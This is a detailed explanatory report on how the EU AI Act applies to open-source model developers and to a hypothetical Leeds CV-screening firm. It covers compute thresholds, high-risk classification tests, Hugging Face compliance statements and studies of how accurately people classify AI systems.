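The provider of an open-source model does not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or the information for other firms. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need to appoint a representative there. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category.

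The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define "open source" more narrowly than many developers do. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do those that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A licence may require credit to the author, require people to share modified versions on the same terms, and include proportionate safety restrictions.

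The developer can't charge for the model either. The Commission's interpretation of charging includes offering a licence that is free for academics but not for companies, making the model available only on the developer's own website next to paid advertisements, and, in most cases, requiring personal data. The developer can still charge for optional support. The developer must also publish the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture, and enough information about its use, capabilities and limitations for others to build with it.

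Some of these conditions can mean more work for developers who are more cautious. An academic who releases a model under a research-only licence to prevent misuse loses the exemption and may have to write the full documentation, while a colleague who releases the same model without restricting its use keeps the exemption.

A developer may also avoid the model duties because the model is not on the market. Supplying a model counts as putting it on the market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for the model. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository as an example, and treats the uploader, not the hosting site, as the provider. A startup that publishes a free model to attract customers is clearly acting commercially, and a student who uploads a weekend experiment probably isn't. The Commission leaves cases in between, such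 as a freelancer who publishes models partly to win clients, to individual assessment.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition contains no number, and few small developers could test for generality. The European Commission therefore proposed an indicative criterion: a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, and the Act's preamble treats a billion parameters, along with a large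 amount of training data, as a sign of generality.

The criterion can misclassify models in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is above the threshold but too narrow to count, while an unusually capable model below the threshold does count. Training compute also doesn't closely follow model size. One of the Commission's sample models has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text.

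The compute threshold also rose in 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains the preliminary guidelines, in which a third of the threshold was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the full threshold was about 10^22. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that the small research models among its earlier examples did not represent what the Act should cover. A developer who finds the older explainer first could wrongly conclude that its model is covered.

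Most small firms fine-tune an existing model, which means they continue its training on their own examples, rather than train one from scratch. Under the guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the firm used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

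Suppose the Leeds firm stops renting its model and downloads an open one with 2.5 billion parameters, which the developer trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For language models of the usual kind, the Commission suggests the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. The original training took about 6 × 2.5 billion × 12 trillion = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and a third of that is 6 × 10^22.

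The firm fine-tunes the model on 400,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, so D is 1.2 billion. The fine-tuning takes 6 × 2.5 billion × 1.2 billion = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. That is one ten-thousandth of the original compute, and the firm would need over 3,000 times as much to reach the threshold. The Commission also provides a formula based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. By that formula, one Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would finish the job in about ten hours.

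P is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out and the test compares only the numbers of training tokens. The firm would need 4 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, or about 1.3 billion CVs used three times each. A company that trained the same model on 5 trillion tokens to teach it several new languages would use 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and become a provider. It would have duties only for its own changes, such as describing the modification and summarizing the new training data.

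If the firm can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of 10^23 (3.3 × 10^22) instead, or a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk. The fine-tuned CV model is still far below the lower figure.

This settles only whether the Leeds firm is the provider of the model. The firm is still the provider of the CV tool and must meet the high-risk duties, however little compute it used. A founder who reads that fine-tuning does not make a firm a provider could easily miss this, because the Act uses "provider" for both roles.

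Compute is also a poor measure of danger. A few hours of fine-tuning can teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests, but this uses too little compute to meet the one-third test. The Commission's guidelines cover such a case in principle, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make the modifier a provider and the test is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* omits this and says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Most developers who look for an answer will probably read the FAQ instead of the guidelines, which are more than 30 pages long.

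Firms outside the EU can also become the provider of a model they did not train or modify. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and someone who obtained the model elsewhere builds it into a product for EU customers, the Commission regards the builder as the model's provider. The Leeds firm could end up in this position by downloading such a model without reading the licence. It would then have to produce documentation and a training summary for a model whose training data it has never seen.

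### What developers on Hugging Face write about the Act

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when the transparency rules also started to apply. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked at whether open-source developers had reacted. They studied Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, which also hosts datasets and small applications called Spaces. Owners can describe each repository on a page called a card.

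They collected the public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, which gave them about 4.2 million cards, over a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (recorded changes to files). They searched these for the Act's name, number and abbreviations. Two people then independently sorted every match by hand and agreed in 96% of cases. They discarded more than half of the matches, mostly because "AIA" was the code for the Arosi language or appeared in garbled text.

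In the end, 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, which is 0.033%, or about one in 3,000. Only 41 discussions and 132 commits did.

Roughly 1,130 of the 1,394 cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners said their model complied with the Act. Others told users in the EU that they were responsible for complying, or warned that the system might be high-risk. The owners seldom explained how they had complied, so readers could not check. Most of the remaining cards were for compliance-checking tools or material about the Act, such as chatbots that answer questions about it.

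A statement on a model card that users are responsible for complying with the Act is correct for only some duties. A user who builds a high-risk product from an open model becomes the provider of that product. But the owner of a general-purpose model cannot use such a statement to pass on its own duty to publish a training summary.

Only nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned from the Act's definitions that the release was probably not subject to the general-purpose model duties. Another wrote that the project was uncertified because no authority existed that could certify it, but this is a weak reason, since the providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas assess themselves. A third declared that the model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold was 10^23 FLOP. That figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act,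 and the guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions above and below the threshold. The owner may still have been right that the model was not general-purpose, but that would exempt it only from the general-purpose duties, not from those that depend on how somebody uses it.

The discussions contain some evidence that the Act has changed what developers do. The owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 announced it was retiring them, partly to prepare for the Act. Users also reported alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person opened ten of them. Other users reported that person for spam three times, and owners hid two of the complaints. That leaves only five discussions as evidence that users watch each other's compliance, and four of them concerned licences and copyright.

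### What their silence can show

Most of those 4.2 million repositories probably have no obligations under the Act, so the 0.033% figure does not measure compliance. When the Commission was preparing its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to the AI Act Service Desk. The share on Hugging Face could well be higher, because the site also hosts datasets, abandoned experiments and many fine-tuned models that fall far below the one-third threshold.

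The duties for general-purpose models probably apply to few of these developers. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* pointed out that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and the Commission says in its guidelines that it expects few modifications to pass the one-third test at present. Even if 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried these duties, to use an illustrative figure, they would be one in 1,000 of the site's 3 million. The 955 model cards with a compliance statement might include most of these models or hardly any, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did not sort the repositories by whether the Act covers them.

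Developers may also comply with the Act without mentioning it. A developer can publish a training summary on the official template without naming the Act, and a Space that calls itself an AI assistant may already give visitors the notice the transparency rules require. The search covered only English text and left out private repositories and those open only to approved users. Some owners may have restricted access because of the Act. Owners of generators already on the market before August also had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output in a machine-readable way, so they didn't yet have to do this in September.

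The low count shows that developers on Hugging Face rarely write down a classification of any kind. If many of them had worked through the Act's questions, one might expect more than nine in 4.2 million to record that it does not apply to them. But a developer who reaches that answer has little reason to publish it, and the count cannot separate those who correctly decided they were outside the Act from those who decided wrongly or never asked. It would be more informative to list the models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and check each for a copyright policy and a training summary.

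### Missing licences

Eligibility for the open-source exemption is easier to check from outside, since it depends on things a developer must publish. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that many developers rely on the exemption just because their work is on Hugging Face. They cite a study by Stalnaker and colleagues in which only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets on the site declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may state their terms elsewhere on the card. But without a licence, copyright law by default doesn't let others modify or redistribute a work. A model that anyone can download may therefore not be open source under the Act. If it isn't, and it is a general-purpose model on the EU market, its provider owes the full documentation.

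The other published information is patchy too. In September 2026 about two thirds of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but some of those cards were nearly empty. A few years earlier, Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that developers rarely filled in the section on limitations, which the Commission now treats as part of the minimum information on a model's use. Kapitsaki found that 3.47% of 11,682 popular dataset cards described where the data came from. A developer who builds a model from datasets without this information would have trouble writing the training summary that is required even of open-source providers.

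Popular work is much better documented. Yang and colleagues found documentation for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The missing documentation matters less than a count of repositories suggests if harm roughly follows use. But downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one recruitment firm could download an obscure model once and use it on every applicant.

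### Open-source developers and the Cyber Resilience Act

It is hard to tell from repositories what developers believe, so surveys are useful. There seems to be no large survey of open-source developers about the AI Act, but the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has run two on a similar law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, with lighter ones for "stewards", organisations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. It excludes non-commercial open-source development. Developers have to work out for themselves which category they are in.

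In January 2025, 62% of 685 survey respondents were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reported that the share a year later was 66% of 843 respondents. The difference could be due to chance, and the second survey reached more people in the United States and Canada, where 72% were unfamiliar with the law. Awareness probably did not fall, but a year of guides, courses and workshops did not visibly raise it.

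In *The CRA Readiness Reality* (Liu, 2026), 41% of respondents who knew something about the law said their organisation had not determined whether it applied, about the same share as the year before, and 54% did not understand the difference between a manufacturer and a steward, compared with 57% in 2025. Of all respondents, 58% were at least slightly familiar with the law, and 59% of those had decided whether it applied to them, so only about a third of all respondents had reached a decision. The survey did not test whether those decisions were correct.

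The non-commercial developers come closest to such a test, because the law doesn't cover their work. Of the 109 in the 2026 survey, 61% were unsure whether the law affected them and 13% believed it did, so at most about a quarter could have correctly said it didn't. The group is small, and some of them may also do paid work that the law covers. The survey also closed before the European Commission published draft guidance on open source in March 2026. Most of these developers wanted clear explanations of how the law applies to individuals and examples of what it does and doesn't cover.

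Like the surveys of small firms, this one probably overstates awareness of the law in the group as a whole. The Linux Foundation recruited respondents through its own subscribers, its partner organisations and social media, which are much the same channels that spread news of the law. Of those who knew about the law, 48% had learned of it from blogs, social media and online discussions, 39% from open-source foundations, and 25% through official EU channels. The Linux Foundation also hosts open-source projects, so it has an interest in how the law treats them.

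Like experience of the GDPR, knowing the Cyber Resilience Act's rules could mislead a developer about the AI Act. Developers can mostly rely on not acting commercially to be exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, but under the AI Act the licence and the use of the system also matter. Someone who has correctly learned that the first law exempts non-commercial open source may not think to check either.

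## How a product is classified under the AI Act

Once the Leeds firm knows it is the provider of its CV tool, it can apply the Act's classification tests in order. The tool is high-risk under these tests, but small changes to it would lead to a different classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the fullest guide to the high-risk tests. It was more than three months late, as Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). The part on listed uses is nearly 150 pages long, and the Commission offers it as a separate download so that firms don't have to open the rest.

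The guidelines are apparently still a draft. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still had only the draft in September, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final version won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a firm that disagrees with it should record its reasons.

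### From AI system to regulated product

The Leeds tool contains a language model, so it is an AI system. A CV filter that works by a fixed rule might fall outside the Act at this first test, even if it rejected more applicants than the model did. The definition depends on how the software works, not on the harm it can do.

The main exclusions cover military and national security systems, systems that exist only for scientific research, and the open-source systems discussed above. None of them applies to a commercial hiring tool. A university group that built the same tool purely to study bias in hiring could rely on the research exclusion, but would lose that exclusion if it let an employer use the tool on real applicants.

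The next test is whether the Act bans the system. The European Commission's overview of the Act lists nine banned practices. The ones closest to hiring are social scoring, emotion recognition in the workplace, and using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as ethnic origin. The Leeds tool does none of these. If the firm added video interviews and scored applicants on how confident their faces looked, the tool would probably become illegal, since the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace.

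The ban on emotion recognition covers only biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts typing rhythm as biometric data but not the content of typed text. The ban would therefore cover software that infers nervousness from an applicant's typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the wording of a cover letter. The cover letter software would still be high-risk because it evaluates applicants.

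The Act's newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers ordinary image generators if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. Stating a harmless purpose therefore isn't enough to exempt a general image generator from the ban.

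The fourth test concerns products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this test if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to the preamble, software that only adds convenience or improves performance has no safety function.

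In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is clearly a safety component. Software that sends lift cars to the busiest floors has no safety function, but its provider still has to consider whether a failure could hurt somebody. The Omnibus also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act, and the EU's machinery law will set equivalent requirements for AI in machines by August 2028. The CV tool is not part of any regulated product, so the firm checks the list next.

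### Recruitment on the Act's list

The Act lists particular uses within each of its eight areas, and the Commission regards the list as exhaustive. A recruitment system is therefore high-risk only if it has a listed use, such as filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add to it.

The Leeds tool performs a listed use because it ranks applicants. The draft gives an example of a ranking tool that is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are the main input to their decision. A recruiter's final say does not change a system's purpose. The Commission also points out that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't add a human reviewer and then call the system low-risk.

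Classification can depend more on who receives the output than on what the software computes. An app that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the ranking to nobody else is outside the listed use, but a system that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is covered, even though both could use the same matching method. The Commission reasons that in the first case the candidate controls the tool and the employer has no part in it.

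Some listed uses, such as credit scoring, cover only systems that evaluate people rather than companies. The draft isn't entirely clear on how this applies to credit scoring. It counts sole traders as natural persons, but in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. A startup that lends to self-employed plumbers and hairdressers would have trouble knowing which passage to follow. Similarly, in hiring, software that compares tenders is not high-risk unless it in effect selects the self-employed person behind the bid.

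### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system in a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if the provider intends it to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that somebody has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
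- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They are all based on the idea that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider that meets one condition does not also have to prove that its system is safe, but a provider that meets none can't use the exemption, however harmless its product seems.

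Software that sorts school applications by the year group each child is applying for performs a narrow procedural task. Software that marks documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" does not, because those labels are a judgement about the evidence. Software that improves a finished piece of work may refine it or flag contradictions, but may not propose a substantially different result. Software that looks for patterns may show an official where a past decision departed from similar ones, but may not work out criteria from old decisions and suggest a new outcome. Preparatory software may give an official the relevant law on a benefits claim, but may not recommend what to do with the claim.

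A system in a listed use that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions that would otherwise exempt it. Profiling has three elements: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating something personal about someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. An AI tool that assesses CVs always processes personal data automatically, so its provider has to consider only the third element. Predicting how well people will do a job meets that element, but sorting them by age or height does not necessarily do so.

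A hiring system can lose its exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. In the Commission's example, a system that compares hiring decisions with past patterns could otherwise be exempt, but it loses the exemption because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

A provider that uses the exemption has no high-risk duties for that system, and neither do its customers, but the provider still has to document its reasoning and register the system. According to the draft, the written assessment should cover the system's intended purpose, why the system falls within a listed use, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The Omnibus kept the registration duty in simplified form after a dispute over whether to drop it.

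### Terms of service that rule out high-risk uses

Because classification depends so much on the intended purpose, a provider might try to settle it with a sentence in its terms of service, such as "not for use in recruitment". In the draft, the Commission rejects this if the provider's other material promotes the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's documents. If the Leeds firm's terms prohibited use in hiring decisions while its website offered to "find your five best applicants", the website would count for more.

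A system can also be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A strict reading would make many general chatbots high-risk unless their providers carefully exclude the listed uses.

This affects the recruitment agency whose office manager set up a chatbot to score applicants. If the supplier had advertised the chatbot for any office task and excluded nothing, the chatbot was arguably high-risk from the start and the supplier was its provider. If the supplier had consistently ruled out hiring, the agency changed the chatbot's purpose and so became its provider. To find out which applies, the agency would have to read the supplier's terms, usage policy and marketing together, which few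 offices are likely to do before trying out a chatbot.

### Agents and products in several parts

A firm might also try dividing its product into parts that each qualify for the exemption. The Commission responds by assessing the parts together. If several AI systems jointly produce output that materially influences a decision about a person in a listed use, they count as one high-risk system. The draft applies this rule to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of linked actions with little supervision.

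Suppose the Leeds firm replaces its tool with three agents. One extracts information from CVs and puts it in a database, one checks professional qualifications against official registers, and one books interviews. The draft exempts each of these functions on its own. But if the third agent books interviews with whichever applicants the first two put forward, the three together decide who gets an interview, so the whole arrangement is high-risk.

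A part keeps its exemption only if it is separable and its output does not materially influence a decision about an individual. This is difficult for firms that sell components. A firm that sells only the CV extractor may not know what its customers connect it to. But it can control the uses it suggests in its own documents, so it would be unwise to advertise the extractor as the first stage of automated shortlisting.

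### Changing one fact about the CV tool

The results below follow the examples and definitions in the draft. Every version is an AI system, and the firm and its customers are otherwise the same.

| What the tool does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Puts every CV into the same layout | Exempt | It describes applications without evaluating them |
| Stores CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has a limited function and no material effect on selection |
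| Takes a recruiter's criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who decides | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and influences the decision |
| Puts CVs into the same layout and predicts how long each applicant would stay in the job | High-risk | The prediction is profiling, which rules out the exemption |
| Suggests improvements to a CV and shows them only to the applicant | Not a listed use | The applicant controls it, outside the employer's process |

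The second and third versions are hard to tell apart. In both, a recruiter searches for something like "welder, five years' experience" and gets a set of CVs. Any search function leaves some people out, so if a developer starts with a plain search box and later adds better matching, the product could move from one class to the other with no clear point at which it changed.

The draft's database example also appears to contain an error. It describes the system as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. A provider has to name the condition it relies on in its written assessment, so one that copies this example would have to guess which condition the Commission meant.

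Profiling is a separate test because it can make an otherwise exempt tool high-risk. A tool that only reformats CVs is exempt, but adding a field that predicts how long each candidate will stay makes it high-risk, even if every recruiter ignores that field. The profiling rule hardly matters for the ranking tool, which already fails all four conditions for exemption.

If a tool that reformats CVs with a language model rewords job titles or leaves out details, its output may affect which candidates look suitable. That makes it harder to defend the claim that the tool only changes the layout.

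The same kind of change affects how other hiring products are classified. Software that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt. If it chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because that choice affects who can get the job.

### Transparency duties and dates

The transparency duties are assessed separately, and they can apply to high-risk systems too. People must be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The first duty doesn't apply to the Leeds tool because applicants never interact with it, but it would if the firm added a chatbot that asked them about their notice period. The second might apply if the tool wrote a paragraph about each applicant, though the exception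 for standard editing probably covers the version that only changes the layout.

The duties start on different dates. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules for listed uses were postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both new dates still stood when the European Parliament updated its timeline in October 2026.

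The Leeds firm therefore has a high-risk system but no high-risk duties yet. It may not have any immediately after 2 December 2027 either, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only once its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that the date of the first sale determines whether a system was already on the market. If one agency buys the tool in November 2027, the firm can keep selling the same version to others without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to meet all of them.

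This protection is less useful for software than for lifts, since every update raises the question of whether the design has changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a version of the tool made for state employment offices would have to meet that deadline.

### How specialists classified 106 systems

Specialists have also struggled with these tests. appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, made the first large attempt to apply them. Its *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 examples from a public library of business uses of AI under the draft versions of the Act.

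appliedAI judged 19 of 106 systems (18%) to be high-risk, 44 (42%) low-risk and one possibly illegal. It could not decide on the other 42 (40%), so the high-risk share was between 18% and 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. appliedAI thought companies would tend to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its conversations with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases would be low-risk.

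The share of unclear cases varied by business function. In human resources, nine of ten systems were high-risk and only one was unclear. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear. In marketing and sales, 13 of 14 were low-risk. A CV tool like the Leeds firm's is therefore one of the easier products to classify, so it is not good evidence that the test is usually this clear.

Lawmakers and the Commission have since addressed several of the uncertainties that appliedAI identified. For example, it was unclear whether companies that are legally required to look for money laundering do so on behalf of the police, which could make their software a law enforcement system. In the 2026 draft, the Commission says that an accounting firm in this position acts on its own behalf, so its software is not high-risk on that ground. appliedAI was also unsure how broadly to read "task allocation"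 in employment. The Commission now says that the listed use covers allocating work by punctuality or performance ratings, but not by neutral facts such as a worker's availability.

The new definition only partly settles what counts as a safety component. It explains what a safety function is, but it still requires a "component". appliedAI's example was software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance, which is often not part of the machine. The provider would still have to decide whether software that monitors a product from outside is a component of it. If somebody classified the same 106 systems again under the current rules, the unclear share would probably be well below 40%.

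### The 628 German startups

A larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, came out in 2026. It covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of AI that they describe on their websites and in product material. A language model first classified each use, and legal experts and other reviewers then checked the results. The institute gave each startup the class of its riskiest use. It left out 69 startups that it could not classify, which gave these results for the other 559:

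| Class | Startups | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 25.4% |
| Transparency duties | 147 | 26.3% |
| Low-risk | 270 | 48.3% |
| Banned | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out the 69 unresolved startups assumes that they resemble the rest. If none were high-risk, the share would be 142 of 628, or about 23%. If all were, it would be 211 of 628, or about 34%. These bounds don't allow for wrong answers among the other 559, and the institute warns that both the model and the human reviewers make mistakes.

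The unresolved share is 11%, compared with 40% in 2023, but the difference does not measure how much clearer the test has become. A startup with one clearly high-risk use counts as high-risk even if all its other uses are doubtful, so the totals leave out doubt about those uses.

Some of the 69 remained unclear because their public descriptions lacked detail. The founders may well find classification easier, since they know more about their products than a reviewer who reads their websites. But vague sales material can lead the Commission to count high-risk uses as intended, so a description that an outside expert can't classify may itself be a legal problem.

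The institute finished its study before the Commission published its draft guidelines and before lawmakers adopted the Omnibus. It expected the Omnibus to have little effect on its results because it thought the law would change dates but not classification rules. However, the Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and changed how the Act treats machinery, so some startups' industrial products may no longer be high-risk. The effect of the draft guidelines is harder to predict because the Commission interprets recruitment broadly but also gives many examples of exempt tools.

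High-risk startups were especially common in health and social care, in transport, and among those selling tools for human resources or operations. The institute also found that investors had so far funded high-risk startups no differently from others. It cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year setting up and maintaining compliance for one product. The institute uses the high-risk share to argue for delaying the rules and giving startups more support, and it works on behalf of firms that would benefit from both. Its comparison with the Commission's forecast makes the share look more surprising than it is, though the institute's interest in the result doesn't make its count wrong.

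### Why 25% does not contradict the Commission's forecast

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The institute concludes that the share among German startups "significantly exceeds" this. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the forecast covers applications while the study classifies each firm by its riskiest application, which gives a firm with several products more chances to be high-risk.

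The 628 startups had about four uses each. If each use had the same probability *p* of being high-risk, independently of the others, the share of firms with at least one high-risk use would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

With *p* at 5% this gives 19% of firms, and with *p* at 15% it gives 48%. The Commission's forecast could therefore be right even given a result like the institute's. A share of 25.4% of firms corresponds to about 7% of uses.

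A firm's uses are not really independent, because a startup that sells one hiring tool probably sells others. This brings the share of uses that are high-risk closer to the share of startups that are. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, about 6% of all uses would be high-risk. If all their uses were high-risk, and they had about as many uses as the other startups, the share would be around a quarter. The study's data are compatible with any share in between, so the true share could be within the Commission's range or well above it.

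The populations also differ. The Commission's estimate covered AI applications in general, including spam filters, stock forecasts and many other tools that companies build for themselves. Startups that sell AI products may be more likely to work in sensitive areas such as health and hiring. The estimate also predates the Article 6(3) exemption, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

The 2023 study is closer to the forecast in one respect, since it counted systems. But the share it found to be high-risk depends heavily on which systems were in the library. Human resources supplied fewer than a tenth of the examples but nearly half of the high-risk systems. Without the human resources examples, 10 of 96 systems would be high-risk, or about 10%. That is in the middle of the Commission's range, although the unclear cases could raise it. The institute already has a classification for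 each of its 2,451 uses, so it could make a much better comparison by counting the high-risk ones.

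## Tests of whether people and online tools classify correctly

The reviewers who sorted the 106 systems and the 628 startups were specialists, and they still left many cases unresolved. A developer usually classifies a single product without that experience, often relying on web searches. Several research groups have tested how well ordinary staff, online questionnaires and language models classify systems. The studies of people are small, and only one scored the answers against correct ones, so they are better evidence of where people make mistakes than of how often.

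### Sixteen people and eight cases

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Tough Decisions?*, gave 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, short descriptions of AI systems and asked them to classify each as banned, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk under the draft AI Act. Four of the eight descriptions were clear cases mentioned in the draft: a spam filter, a chatbot, a system that recognises patients' emotions, and one that identifies political protesters from biometric data. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases, and included a device that detects when truck drivers are tired and plays a sound to keep them driving.

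Each participant first classified four cases using only their own reading of the Act. They then classified the other four with a 20-question decision tree that Hanif and colleagues at Delft University of Technology had built from the draft. On the clear cases, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 66.7% among the non-lawyers and from 71.4% to 78.6% among the lawyers. The researchers conclude that the tree considerably improves the accuracy of people without legal training.

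Each of those rises amounts to one answer, which a reader can work out from the table showing who saw which case. The first participant classified cases 1 to 4 without the tree and cases 5 to 8 with it, the second started at case 2, and so on in rotation. The clear cases were numbers 1, 2, 7 and 8. A participant who started at case 1 therefore had two clear cases in each half, while one who started at case 3 had none in the first half and all four in the second. In total, non-lawyers gave 18 answers on clear cases in each half, and lawyers gave 14.

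| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers, correct on clear cases | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Lawyers, correct on clear cases | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Agreement among all 16, clear cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among all 16, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The answers in the two columns also come from partly different people. Two of the lawyers saw all four clear cases with the tree, so they gave eight of the 14 answers in that column and none in the other. Another lawyer saw the clear cases only without the tree. If one of these three was slightly better or worse at the task than the rest, that could explain a difference of one answer. Everybody also used the tree second, after practising on four cases, which Hanif and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

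The overall score without help, 21 correct answers out of 32 on cases that the law itself mentions, is more useful. It is about the closest available measure of P(C | H, R), the share of developers who choose the right class once they know the rule and their role, but it is not very close. The participants spent about a minute and a half on each case and worked from a sentence or two about somebody else's product, whereas a developer knows the product and can take a week. The draft also lacked the Article 6(3) exemption, so the experiment did not cover one of the hardest parts of the current test. All seven lawyers already knew the AI Act, while eight of the nine non-lawyers did not, so the lawyers' better scores may reflect familiarity with the Act more than legal training.

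The hard cases had no settled right answer, so Hanif and colleagues measured only whether people agreed with each other. They list two possible classes for two of the four hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of agreement, is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance. On the hard cases it was 0.23 without the tree and 0.09 with it, and among non-lawyers using the tree it was −0.03.

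On the clear cases, non-lawyers agreed with each other more often when they used the decision tree, but lawyers agreed slightly less often. On the hard cases, the tree probably just moved the disagreement to an earlier point. One of these cases was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Two people who see that robot differently will answer one of the tree's 20 questions differently and end up on different branches.

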